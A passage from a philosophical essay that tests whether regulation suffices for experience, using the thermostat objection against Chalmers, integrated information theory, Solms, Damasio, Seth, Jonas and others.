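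Experience could also fall to zero gradually. Suppose a system has no experience unless it can make and use more than ten distinctions, and each distinction beyond ten makes its experience equally richer. Richness then falls smoothly from the dog to the slug and reaches zero well before the thermostat, which makes only one or two distinctions. I made up the figure of ten, and Chalmers could fairly ask why it isn't nine. But the example shows that we can accept everything he says about dogs, mice and fish and still deny that thermostats feel anything.

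The series also assumes that a slug differs from a thermostat only in having more of the same thing. But unlike a thermostat, a slug learns and has several needs that can conflict. If experience depends on an ability of that kind, a system without the ability has no experience, regardless of how many parts it has.

Chalmers presents this as one reasonable possibility but says he has not demonstrated it. He also says he is much less confident that experience is everywhere than that it is something beyond the physical facts. In a more cautious version of his view, simple systems have only "protophenomenal" properties, unfamiliar ingredients from which experience is made.

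If the argument applies to a thermostat, it is hard to avoid applying it to other things, such as rocks. A rock expands in the sun and contracts at night, so it too has states that make a difference, and Chalmers accepts that there would be experience associated with it. The argument doesn't depend on keeping a temperature steady. A thermometer has as much information as a thermostat, and so does a thermostat with its heater unplugged, as long as its switch still moves.

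If Chalmers is right that all information is accompanied by experience, then anything that maintains a variable has experience, but because it carries information, not because it regulates. His view would therefore make the objection's premise false, while giving little support to the theory that regulation produces experience.

### Stuck to the wall

Chalmers says that anyone who finds the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy should explain why. In *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, Wilson (2018) does so by asking readers to imagine losing their abilities one by one. Someone who couldn't speak and was no more inventive than a cat would still be conscious. But if their behaviour were no more flexible than a thermostat's, it would be reasonable to conclude that they weren't conscious, just as it is with a corpse.

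Immobility is only a rough sign that something lacks consciousness, since people with locked-in syndrome can hardly move and are fully conscious. Wilson's main argument is that consciousness evolved because some of the things animals do to survive, such as learning a new skill or dealing with something unexpected, are hard to automate. She cites patients with blindsight, who can post a letter through a slot whether it is horizontal or vertical, but don't know what to do when there is one of each. On her view, consciousness presents an animal with a world in which it can choose. Because a thermostat "is stuck to the wall," as she puts it, it has no choices to make and no use for such a world.

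Movement can't be the whole difference, because an engineer can put a thermostat on wheels. Wilson uses Valentino Braitenberg's toy vehicles, which have sensors wired to their wheels and approach or avoid a stimulus, as examples of what unconscious mechanisms can do. So her argument depends mainly on choosing, and on the nervous system that makes it possible.

Wilson also considers the objection that evolution may have found a use for something that also exists elsewhere. Fireflies evolved the ability to glow, but stars and light bulbs shine without having evolved it. She replies that a synthetic animal with sense organs and a unified nervous system might one day be conscious. She therefore doesn't hold what Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, calls organicism, the view that only a biological organism can have a mind comparable to ours. He says that few philosophers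 hold it today. Given her concession, Wilson can't rule out consciousness in a thermostat on the ground that it isn't alive.

Chalmers could object that Wilson has explained why animals need to make flexible choices, but not why choosing should feel like anything. Wilson replies that we don't have to solve that problem before judging where experience is likely to be. We know of experience in animals that make decisions, and our inability to explain it there is no reason to expect it in electrons.

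Her most persuasive point is about what the claim means. She says that when people who think experience is everywhere speak of a "very simple" experience, the phrase is only a placeholder, and they aren't entitled to picture the sort of experience a worm might have. Chalmers has already withdrawn the suggestion of black, white and grey, so it is hard to say what experience he still attributes to the thermostat, beyond saying that its states differ.

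### A package of capacities

The philosopher Robert Kirk tries to specify what a thermostat lacks. He argues that experience requires a "basic package" of capacities, which can be less sophisticated than philosophers often assume. Hauser (2006), in a review of Kirk's *Zombies and Consciousness*, lists them. The system must:

- start and control its own behaviour using incoming and stored information
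- acquire and keep information about its surroundings
- interpret that information
- assess its situation
- choose between courses of action
- have goals.

Kirk calls a system with the whole package of capacities a decider. A thermostat uses incoming information to control its heater, and it stores one bit when the temperature is between its two switching points. With some generosity, we could call 20 °C its goal. But it doesn't choose between courses of action, since its rule allows only one response in each situation, and it can't interpret a reading or assess what the reading means.

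Being a decider is still not enough, because a decider might act on information unconsciously, as people with blindsight do. Kirk therefore also requires some of the incoming information to be "directly active", meaning that it immediately affects how the system interprets and decides, whether or not it is relevant to the system's current goals. His example is his cat, which sees a mouse nearby while it hears a dog barking in the distance. The sight and the sound strike the cat differently, and it can immediately use both in deciding what to do. Kirk argues that it would be incoherent to suppose that a decider with directly active information felt nothing.

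Hauser accepts much of the book but doesn't see why these functions, or any others, must come with experience. The same doubt applies to using these functions together to test whether a thermostat has experience. Chalmers asked for a missing ingredient that experience obviously requires, and the ability to choose between actions is a reasonable candidate but not an obvious one.

The package is also easier to build than it looks. The office heating controller that simulates its plans a day ahead compares courses of action and picks one. Kirk can deny that it really chooses or interprets, since he means these words in their ordinary senses, as we use them after careful reflection. But then we have to judge whether the controller really chooses, and that judgment may be no more reliable than a judgment about whether it feels anything.

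### A loop through the room

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more exact criterion. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ, which measures how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Roughly, Φ is how much the system changes when one part no longer influences the rest, with the part chosen to make that change as small as possible.

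Critics often say that integrated information theory makes thermostats conscious. Brette said so too, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, until a reader, Benoît Girard, pointed out that the 2014 version of the theory assigns a Φ of zero to any purely feedforward device, in which signals travel only one way. If the sensor affects the switch but the switch never affects the sensor, cutting the switch's influence on the sensor changes nothing. Φ measures the loss from the least damaging cut, so it is zero. The size of the device makes no difference, so a circuit with 92 inputs, 19 outputs and no loops would also score zero.

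Brette replied that a thermostat isn't exactly feedforward if we count its surroundings. The switch turns on the heater, the heater warms the air, and the air warms the sensor. When we apply the theory to the thermostat alone, we treat everything outside it as a fixed background, so this loop doesn't count. But we can also apply the theory to the sensor, switch, heater and air as one system. They form a ring, so however we divide them in two, each part affects the other, and Φ could be above zero.

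A thermostat keeps a room warm only as part of a loop that includes the heater and the air, so someone who thinks keeping a variable in range is enough for consciousness could say that the whole loop has the experience. Under integrated information theory, however, only the system with the highest Φ among those that overlap is conscious. The heating loop would need a higher Φ than every system it overlaps with, including the smaller ones inside it. Whether it has one depends on details such as how we divide the air into parts, so we can't quickly tell from the theory whether the loop is conscious.

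The thermostat also contains a smaller loop. Between 19.5 and 20.5 °C the switch stays where it is, so its present position helps determine its next one. If a part's influence on itself counts, the thermostat might have to get a tiny score after all. But keeping the temperature steady adds nothing to the score for either loop, since two relays that hold each other on also form a loop without regulating anything.

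### Frozen time and a random sensor

Brette doubts that thermostats are conscious, whatever their score. He argues that experience needs change, so a device that sits in a fixed state can't experience anything. He compares this to the television series *Bewitched*, in which a witch twitches her nose and everyone else freezes, experiencing nothing until she twitches it again.

Chalmers says he doesn't know whether a thermostat could have an experience while its state is constant, and notes the intuition that some activity is necessary. If Brette is right, a thermostat that runs its heater for twenty minutes and rests it for an hour might still have an experience each time it switches, which is twice every eighty minutes. His argument would limit the thermostat's experience to those moments without ruling it out.

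Brette also argues that a thermostat's state carries information about temperature only for an outside observer. If someone replaced the sensor with a random number generator, the rest of the device would work the same way. He concludes that the thermostat can't be conscious of temperature. This seems right, but Chalmers never claimed that the thermostat was conscious of temperature. He gave it three states that feel different, not a feeling of warmth. Another reader of Brette's post pointed out that an electric current in the visual cortex makes a person see a flash of light that isn't there. So an artificial signal can change what an experience is about, or leave it about nothing, without removing the experience.

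Brette then asks what a tiny scientist living inside a thermostat could discover. She would receive a signal that is either on or off. Since the heater always follows the signal, she would see one thing switching back and forth, and with a memory she might notice a rhythm. If she could choose when to heat, she would find that heating changes the signal after a delay, and that the signal takes longer to change back if she heats for longer. From such regularities she could work out something like the concept of temperature. An ordinary thermostat has neither the memory nor the freedom to do this, which is a good reason to deny that it perceives a world but does not prove that it feels nothing.

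### What a low score can prove

A more recent approach, set out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), sorts theories of consciousness into five levels according to what consciousness depends on in each theory: a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as a living body, or its relation to its surroundings. Each level has its own list of indicators. The user decides how much confidence to place in each level, and a statistical model combines these judgements with the evidence to give an overall probability that the system can be conscious.

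The model was tested on a human being and a thermostat as checks of face validity, to see whether it gave sensible answers in cases where most people think they know the answer. It passed both checks. If we already believe that thermostats feel nothing, this result is a reason to trust the model, but it can't also be a reason to hold that belief.

The overall probability is a weighted average, so it depends on which theories receive any weight. Suppose someone thinks that a thermostat has one chance in a thousand of meeting the requirements at each of the five levels. However she divides her confidence among them, the average is 0.001. If she then moves 10 per cent of her confidence to the view that all information comes with experience, the result is

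0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

The probability has risen a hundredfold, although she has learned nothing new about thermostats. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence. Their results for present-day language models run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 under different assumptions, and they warn against treating this as an experimentally established range. A low score for a thermostat therefore shows that most theories rule out experience in thermostats, which Chalmers never denied.

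### How much the intuition is worth

Most people who accept the premise that a thermostat has no experience do so because the alternative strikes them as absurd. Searle similarly treated it as a plain fact that thermostats have no beliefs, but his remark wasn't about experience. Chalmers suspects that some of the resistance to the idea of a conscious thermostat comes from confusing experience with intelligence or self-awareness, which a thermostat clearly lacks. He also thinks we see no place for experience in a thermostat because we understand it so well, and that we would see none in a brain either if we understood it equally well.

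Looking inside a brain or a thermostat won't settle whether it has experience. But we have better reason to attribute experience to brains, because each of us knows from our own case that at least one brain comes with it. We extend this to other people and to dogs because they resemble us in many relevant ways, while a thermostat resembles us in very few.

People have sometimes misjudged which things can feel, including by denying feeling to things that have it. Wilson notes that in the middle of the last century it was common to deny experiences to all animals except humans, and that scientific opinion has since changed dramatically. We should therefore be less than certain that thermostats feel nothing. That intuition still has some value, because biologists changed their minds about animals after finding out what animals could do, and there are no similar discoveries to make about a switch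 and a strip of metal.

The objection can work without certainty. If maintaining a variable were enough for experience, thermostats would have experience. The theory therefore can't be more probable than its consequence:

P(maintaining a variable suffices) ≤ P(thermostats have experience)

Someone who gives thermostats a 1 per cent chance of feeling anything can give the theory a probability of at most 1 per cent, unless she finds evidence for it strong enough to change her mind about thermostats. A reader whom Chalmers has persuaded that the chance is 30 per cent could consistently give the theory any probability up to that, and a critic would need a different argument to persuade her to lower it.

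## Theories that derive feeling from bodily regulation

Several neuroscientists think experience began with feelings such as hunger, thirst and breathlessness, which help an animal keep its bodily states in range. This is nearly the opposite of Chalmers's view that whether a thermostat has experience has nothing to do with its keeping the room warm. The thermostat objection threatens the neuroscientists' theories more than any others, since a thermostat also keeps a variable in range.

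Theorists who derive feeling from bodily regulation are aware of the thermostat objection. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms (2019) writes that he does not believe thermostats are conscious. He doesn't claim that all living things are conscious either, although all of them regulate their internal states. The objection therefore counts against the view that regulation alone is enough for consciousness, which Solms doesn't hold. But he and the other theorists have to require something beyond regulation, and a critic can ask whether a slightly better thermostat could have that too.

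### How a need becomes a feeling

In Solms's theory, a need is a departure from the range that homeostasis maintains. Reflexes correct most departures, but they work only in the situations they evolved for. *Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022) describes someone in a burning building full of carbon dioxide. Breathing usually keeps her blood gases in range, but here it can't, and she has no reflex for choosing which way to go. She starts to feel that she is suffocating. If the feeling gets worse as she climbs the stairs, she turns back, and if it eases on the way down, she keeps going. Solms thinks feeling evolved to let an animal find out whether an untried action is working while it can still change course.

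Solms next argues that an animal can't add its needs together. Suppose its thirst is 6 out of 10 and its sleepiness 4 out of 10, for a total need of 10 out of 20. If only the total mattered, the animal could lower it by sleeping and never drink. With a thirst of 10 and a sleepiness of 0, its total would be the same, but it would be dying. It has to keep track of each need separately, and Solms infers that the needs must differ in quality. He thinks this is why hunger feels different from thirst.

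An animal also can't act on every need at once. It can't eat and sleep at the same time, for example, so it has to give one need priority, depending on how urgent each is and what opportunities it has. Solms places this choice in the periaqueductal grey, a column of tissue in the midbrain that receives signals about unmet needs from all the body's control centres. On his theory, the animal feels the need that gets priority, while reflexes continue to handle the rest.

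The last step brings in uncertainty. Solms uses a quantity called precision, written ω, for how much confidence the brain places in a signal or a plan. If e is the prediction error, the gap between what the brain expected and what its senses register, then for a single need his equations reduce to

F = ½(ωe² − ln ω)

dω/dt = ½(1/ω − e²)

In Solms's theory, a self-maintaining system acts to keep its free energy (F) low. It also adjusts its precision (ω), or confidence, until ω = 1/e², where e is the size of its errors. If the errors are usually about 0.5, precision settles at 4, and if they double to 1, it falls to 1. He identifies feeling with this adjustment of confidence. An animal feels bad when it becomes less certain of meeting the need that has priority, and good when it becomes more certain.

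A thermostat registers a departure from a range, but it fails at the next step, ranking, because it has only one variable. It also has no confidence to adjust, since it responds to every cold reading in the same way. An engineer could easily add this by making the thermostat predict the room's temperature, record its errors, and rely less on its predictions as the errors grew. That would satisfy the equation, but Solms would still not call the thermostat conscious, because it would have no competing needs and no choice to make.

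### A machine that ranks its needs

Suppose a cleaning robot has to keep its battery charged, its motor cool and its wheels free of hair. A table in its program ranks these needs, so it cools the motor first, then charges the battery, then clears the wheels. The robot has several needs of different kinds and gives one of them priority. Solms can still deny that it feels anything, because he accepts that a long enough list of rules could rank an animal's needs in every predictable situation. He thinks feeling is necessary only in situations the rules don't cover.

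Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, describe a program meant to meet this condition too. Their agent lives in a simple virtual world and has three needs. It estimates which need is most pressing, chooses a plan, and adjusts its confidence in the plan as results come in. They think such an agent may plausibly feel something.

Solms and his co-authors consider a test from animal research. Zebrafish return to a place where experimenters have given them a drug such as cocaine, although the drug meets no nutritional need. The natural explanation is that they like how it feels. At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness informally voted this the most convincing single test. Solms and his co-authors predict that their agent would pass by returning to a place where signals had wrongly led it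 to expect that a need would be met, but they report no results. They don't think a pass would settle the matter, since an unconscious machine with a faulty sensor could also pass, so they rely on the mechanism instead.

Their argument from the mechanism is that the agent's states are good or bad for the agent, that they differ in quality, and that only some of them get priority. They think a state with all these features just is a feeling. But each feature also occurs where nobody suspects a feeling. Drought is bad for a tomato plant, a spreadsheet keeps weight and height in separate columns, and an operating system constantly selects which program to run next. The three features might produce a feeling together even if none does alone, but that needs a separate argument.

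The argument about quality is especially doubtful. Solms and colleagues rightly say that a simple weighted sum of needs would be dangerous, but they grant that an agent must eventually compare its plans on a single scale. An agent can protect several needs with one number if the penalty for each need rises steeply near its limit. If a need of size x carries a penalty of 1/(10 − x), a thirst of 6 and a sleepiness of 4 add up to a penalty of about 0.42, whereas a thirst of 9.9 with no sleepiness gives 10.1, so the animal would drink. The formula keeps the needs separate without giving either one a felt quality.

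They also stress that the agent has only sensor readings from which to infer the state of its body and its world, so it has a point of view and can be wrong. The same is true of McCarthy's electric blanket control, which responds to a draught as if the room were cold. Unlike the blanket control, the agent represents its own uncertainty, but so does a weather program that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain.

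In 2019 Solms conceded that something unconscious could conceivably do the job that feeling does in animals. He compared feeling to legs, which animals use for walking although it is possible to move around without them. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who doubts that feeling has a function in animals. But it weakens the case that the artificial agent has feelings, because a machine could rank its needs under uncertainty without them, just as it could move without legs.

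So a machine that ranked its needs could meet Solms's conditions, and a critic could use it as a new counterexample. It would be weaker than the thermostat example, because people are much less sure that such a machine feels nothing.

### Damasio, Seth and the living body

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed an earlier theory of this kind. As Solms summarises it, a feeling registers the state of the body on a biological scale of values. Pleasant feelings register that the chances of survival and reproduction are improving, and unpleasant ones that they are worsening. Damasio later extended the theory so that feelings also register the state of the brain's systems for instincts such as attachment, rage and play.

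Requiring a system to register its own condition excludes a thermostat, which measures the room and not itself. Its wiring could be about to melt without affecting its reading. But a laptop measures the temperature of its own processor, slows down when it gets too hot, and switches itself off before the heat can damage it. If registering one's own condition were enough for feeling, a laptop would have feelings. Damasio therefore needs to say that a laptop's condition doesn't matter to the laptop in the way an animal's condition matters to the animal.

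According to Chandaria and colleagues, Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, thinks a basic form of consciousness consists in the brain's predictions about the inside of the body, which we experience as feeling good or bad. For example, a racing heart might feel unremarkable after a flight of stairs but alarming in an armchair, because the brain explains the same heartbeat differently. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth also holds that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His view therefore excludes thermostats, which aren't alive, without implying that bacteria and trees have experiences.

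This view requires Seth to explain why life matters. Part of his answer is that some things a body does, such as digestion and metabolism, depend on particular materials. A computer can simulate digestion, but it won't digest anything. If consciousness is like digestion, running the right program isn't enough. Seth presents this as a reason to doubt that a machine could be conscious and doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. He also allows that life need not be based on carbon.

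Solms rejects Seth's view that a feeling is a perception of the body. He argues that the brain can perceive things unconsciously, so it might also perceive the body without feeling anything. He also cites patients who still report feelings after losing the insula, a part of the cortex that many theorists connect with sensing the body.

They also disagree about machines. Solms and colleagues quote a passage in which Seth accepts that robots with physical bodies could have a real, non-biological form of homeostasis. But their own agent has no physical body. Its energy is a number in a program that someone can restart if the energy runs out. On Seth's view, this may be only a simulation of regulation.

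### Regulation that nobody feels

Solms himself uses blood pressure to show that homeostasis can be unconscious even in people. Blood acidity is another example. It normally stays between pH 7.35 and 7.45 because the brainstem adjusts breathing and the kidneys remove excess acid, and nobody feels these small corrections.

High blood pressure is an awkward case for Solms too. He says a need becomes conscious when reflexes can't deal with it, but people's reflexes can fail to correct dangerously high blood pressure for years without them feeling anything. Solms could reply that feelings evolved only for problems an animal could solve by acting, and that our ancestors could do little about their blood pressure. This is plausible, but it means that even a serious unmet need isn't enough for a feeling.

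Thin air creates a similar difficulty for Damasio's formula. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, and a pilot whose cabin has lost pressure keeps breathing it out, so the signal that normally produces air hunger is absent. His chances of survival are falling fast, but he may feel well, or even cheerful, until he passes out from lack of oxygen. Feelings can at best reflect the signals the body monitors, and those signals are an imperfect guide to survival.

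Breathing also provides a comparison between felt and unfelt regulation of the same variable in the same person. Normally you don't notice your brainstem keeping carbon dioxide in range, but if you hold your breath for a minute, you feel a strong urge to breathe. The brainstem monitors carbon dioxide in both cases, so monitoring and correcting it can't explain why you feel only one of them.

This supports Solms's view that feeling needs something more, but it's less clear that it needs uncertainty. Someone who holds her breath on purpose is certain that breathing will end the discomfort, yet the discomfort grows. Solms might say that she becomes less and less confident that her current plan, to keep holding her breath, will meet her need for air. But then "uncertainty" means little more than that the need is getting worse, which a thermostat also registers.

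### Patients without awareness and children without cortex

People in a vegetative state sleep, wake and open their eyes, but show no sign of awareness. Many of them breathe without a machine and keep their temperature and blood pressure fairly steady. If they have no experience, a whole human body can regulate itself without feeling anything. That would be much stronger evidence that regulation is not enough for consciousness than a single variable that is regulated without being felt.

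However, as with the patients tested with magnetic pulses, some may be aware but unable to show it. Researchers can test for this by asking a patient to imagine an action, such as opening and closing a hand, and looking for the matching brain activity. In 2024, Yelena Bodien and her colleagues reported signs of this activity in a substantial minority of patients who made no visible response to commands. A patient who fails the test may still be conscious, since healthy people sometimes fail it too. These patients show that regulation can continue without outward signs of feeling. In some of them it probably continues without feeling, but we can't be sure which ones.

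Solms thinks his theory explains the vegetative state. He and his colleagues report that damage to the periaqueductal grey leaves people awake but without emotional responses or intentions. We should expect this if the separate control loops keep working after the brain can no longer rank needs. But the damage might also disconnect other parts of the brain that consciousness requires, so these cases don't show that the ranking is itself the feeling.

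Solms's other evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid in place of most of the cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker, whom Solms quotes at length, read more than 26,000 emails between their parents and carers, and in 2004 spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old. The children smiled and laughed, and arched their backs and cried when they disliked something. They preferred familiar people, toys and tunes. Some learned to kick hanging trinkets to make a noise and seemed pleased when it worked. Several had absence seizures, and their parents could tell when a child was "gone" and when she was back.

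Solms concludes that these children have feelings and that the brainstem produces them. Most theorists accept that the cortex needs the brainstem, since brainstem damage as small as a match head can cause a coma, but they usually think the brainstem only powers the cortex, as a power supply powers a television. Solms replies that a power supply alone shows no pictures, whereas these children respond with appropriate emotions.

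This is impressive evidence, but the children can't tell anyone how they feel, and although they lack most of the cortex, many still have some of it. Solms adds that adults report strong emotions when surgeons stimulate the brainstem and nearby areas with electrodes. But those adults have a cortex, which may contribute to the feeling. Neither group shows directly that the brainstem alone is enough for feeling.

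If Solms is right about the children, theories that require a workspace in the cortex for experience face a serious problem. Theories that say regulation is enough for feeling get little support, because these children also learn, have preferences and look for ways to get what they enjoy.

### Having something to lose

A thermostat doesn't suffer if the room gets cold. Its owner chose the 20 °C setting and is the one who feels the cold. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar objection to the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues, arguing that it confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo they used as an example serves the purpose of whoever fires it but has no purpose of its own.

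Jonas thought an organism has its own purpose because it exists only as long as it keeps taking in food and energy, rebuilding its parts and getting rid of waste. A rock, by contrast, can stay a rock without doing anything. Because an organism dies if it stops, warmth and food are good for the organism itself, whatever anybody else wants.

The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that precariousness isn't enough to make things better or worse from the organism's point of view. A cell that only maintains itself either keeps going or dies. To respond to degrees of danger, it also has to register that it is approaching a limit and change its behaviour before reaching it. The philosopher Evan Thompson used ideas like these to argue that life and mind share a basic organisation, but he has been cautious about whether a single cell feels anything.

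This argument explains well why a set point belongs to an organism and not to an owner. It doesn't explain feeling, because something can be good for a living thing without that thing feeling it. Water is good for a tomato plant, and the plant can adjust to drought by closing the pores in its leaves before it wilts. If the plant feels nothing, then having something to lose and acting in time to protect it aren't enough for feeling.

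Precariousness also seems to vary by degree in ways that feeling doesn't. In intensive care, machines may take over a patient's breathing, clean her blood and control her temperature. Her body then does much less to maintain itself, but if she is awake, she can feel as much pain as anyone. A defender can reply that her cells still have to keep themselves alive and her brain still tracks the state of her body. That's true, but it moves the requirement from the whole organism to its cells or its brain.

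In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots that are vulnerable to damage. Most robots have hard bodies, in which small changes go undetected until something breaks. They suggested using soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could register strain and damage across its body and act to keep itself intact. They did not report a robot that felt anything, but they thought such a machine could develop an equivalent of feeling, and that its vulnerability would give its decisions meaning for the machine itself.

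The proposed robot improves on the laptop because it would use the state of its whole body to guide everything it does. But a builder can make a machine vulnerable without making it more sophisticated.

### A thermostat that the cold can destroy

Suppose a thermostat contains a sealed tube of water that cracks if the room falls below 0 °C, and the leak permanently ruins the circuit. If the thermostat fails to run the heater on a freezing night, it destroys itself. A second thermostat in the next room is identical except that its circuit is frost-proof. As long as both rooms stay above freezing, the two devices work in the same way, and it would be strange if one of them had feelings because of an accident that has never happened.

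A defender of Jonas can point out that the fragile thermostat still keeps the room at 20 °C for its owner, well above the temperature at which it would break. We can instead set it to 2 °C in an empty garage, where it protects only itself. Di Paolo might object that it doesn't register how close it is to breaking, so we can add a sensor that measures the pressure in the tube and turns the heater up further as the danger grows. The thermostat can break, and it now detects that danger and acts in time to prevent it. But it is still a very simple device, and few people would say that the extra sensor had given it a feeling.

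The difference Bechtel and Bich pointed out remains, since even this thermostat doesn't make or repair its own parts. Philosophers who appeal to precariousness generally have self-production in mind, so the example doesn't refute them. It does show that vulnerability contributes little on its own and that the argument depends mainly on self-production. But bacteria also produce themselves, so a defender of the argument has to either accept that bacteria feel or add a further condition.

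Solms would exclude the garage thermostat more easily, since it has only one need. A program with three simulated needs might meet his criterion but would fail Jonas's, because it has no life to lose. A bacterium meets Jonas's criterion, but it may not have to choose between its needs in the way Solms requires.

### Learning what is good and bad

In *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) combine the idea of having something to lose with learning. They presume that there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat, although it processes information about heat, and ask why there is something it is like to process some other information. Their answer begins with valence, the attraction or repulsion that physical states have for a self-organising system. In their account, an organism first sorts the world into better and worse, and only later builds neutral ideas such as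 "red" out of what has attracted or repelled it.

Bennett and his co-authors support this order by proving, within their formal model, that the learner that generalises best has to start from valence. Many rules may fit an organism's past, and this learner keeps the rule that commits it to the least. For example, "avoid this smell" and "avoid this smell near rivers" might both have worked so far, but the shorter rule leaves more possibilities open.

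From there, they describe a hierarchy of selves. An organism with a first-order self can tell the changes it causes from those that happen to it, as when a fly distinguishes its own turning from movement of the scene. An organism with a second-order self can also predict how others see it. They argue that an organism has experience if and only if it has a first-order self, and that access consciousness also requires a second-order self because it involves communicating meaning.

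An ordinary thermostat has no first-order self, because it can't distinguish warming caused by its heater from warming caused by the sun. But an engineer could build a controller that learns that the heating adds 3 °C an hour and, when the room warms by 4 °C in an hour, attributes the extra degree to the sun. In this one respect, it would distinguish its own effects from other changes. Bennett and colleagues could answer that the controller isn't a self-organising body under pressure to survive, and that its software adapts only at one level, whereas an organism's cells and organs adapt too. These differences are real, but the case for excluding the controller would then depend largely on them, and the theorem doesn't show that either one produces experience. It shows what a good learner must represent. Getting from representing something as bad to feeling bad requires a further step, the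 same one that Solms needed.

Bennett and his co-authors also think that experience without access is common and that access without experience is implausible. If Anthropic's language model has access to its contents but feels nothing, their second claim is wrong. To defend it, they would have to say either that the model lacks real access or that it has experiences.

### Inheriting the consequences

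Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, draws the line without mentioning good and bad at all. He looks for a process that has to live with the results of what it did earlier, and he sets four conditions:

- The process continues through an unbroken chain of physical causes.
- It settles between alternatives itself, even if something outside triggers the choice.
- Its choices change the conditions under which it makes later choices.
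- The consequences stay within its own history, so no copy can inherit them in its place.

Khadangi claims that a process that meets these four conditions is a candidate for having experience. He also conjectures, more boldly, that any process that meets them has a minimal form of experience, and that nothing else does. He admits that a process might meet all four and feel nothing, in which case the conjecture would be false.

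He excludes an ordinary thermostat because its switching doesn't rebuild the organisation that produces its later switching. Someone could replace it with an equivalent unit without interrupting any history of consequences built up inside it.

This exclusion is less secure than it looks. Khadangi says that even a brief change of state can meet his third condition if it affects a later choice. The single bit that a thermostat retains between its two limits has such an effect, because it determines which limit the room will reach next. Each switching also wears the metal contacts slightly and permanently, so after some years the thermostat's own past can change when they open and close. The possibility of replacing the thermostat doesn't exclude it either, because Khadangi argues elsewhere that the mere existence of a backup doesn't prevent a process from being a subject. To exclude thermostats,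 he needs to say how much of its own organisation a process must change.

He refuses to solve such problems by requiring a certain level of complexity. If a bacterium or a simple learning controller meets his conditions, he accepts that it has a minimal kind of experience, without thought, language or anything like human suffering. He considers a threshold unjustified if its only purpose is to exclude simple systems. This is consistent, but it means he can't exclude the garage thermostat for being simple. How that device runs the heater determines whether it will survive to keep operating, and if it fails, the damage is permanent. It seems to come closer to meeting his conditions than a living-room thermostat does.

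Bennett and his co-authors have a clearer reason to exclude both devices, because neither learns which events it has caused. Khadangi's view applies more widely, even to parts of a single body. If two parts of an organism would each still meet his conditions with the connections between them cut, he counts them as separate candidates, and on his conjecture each has its own experience. He calls this a risky prediction. If it is right, the circuit that controls someone's blood pressure might feel something that she doesn't, so her not feeling the regulation wouldn't show that it happens without feeling.
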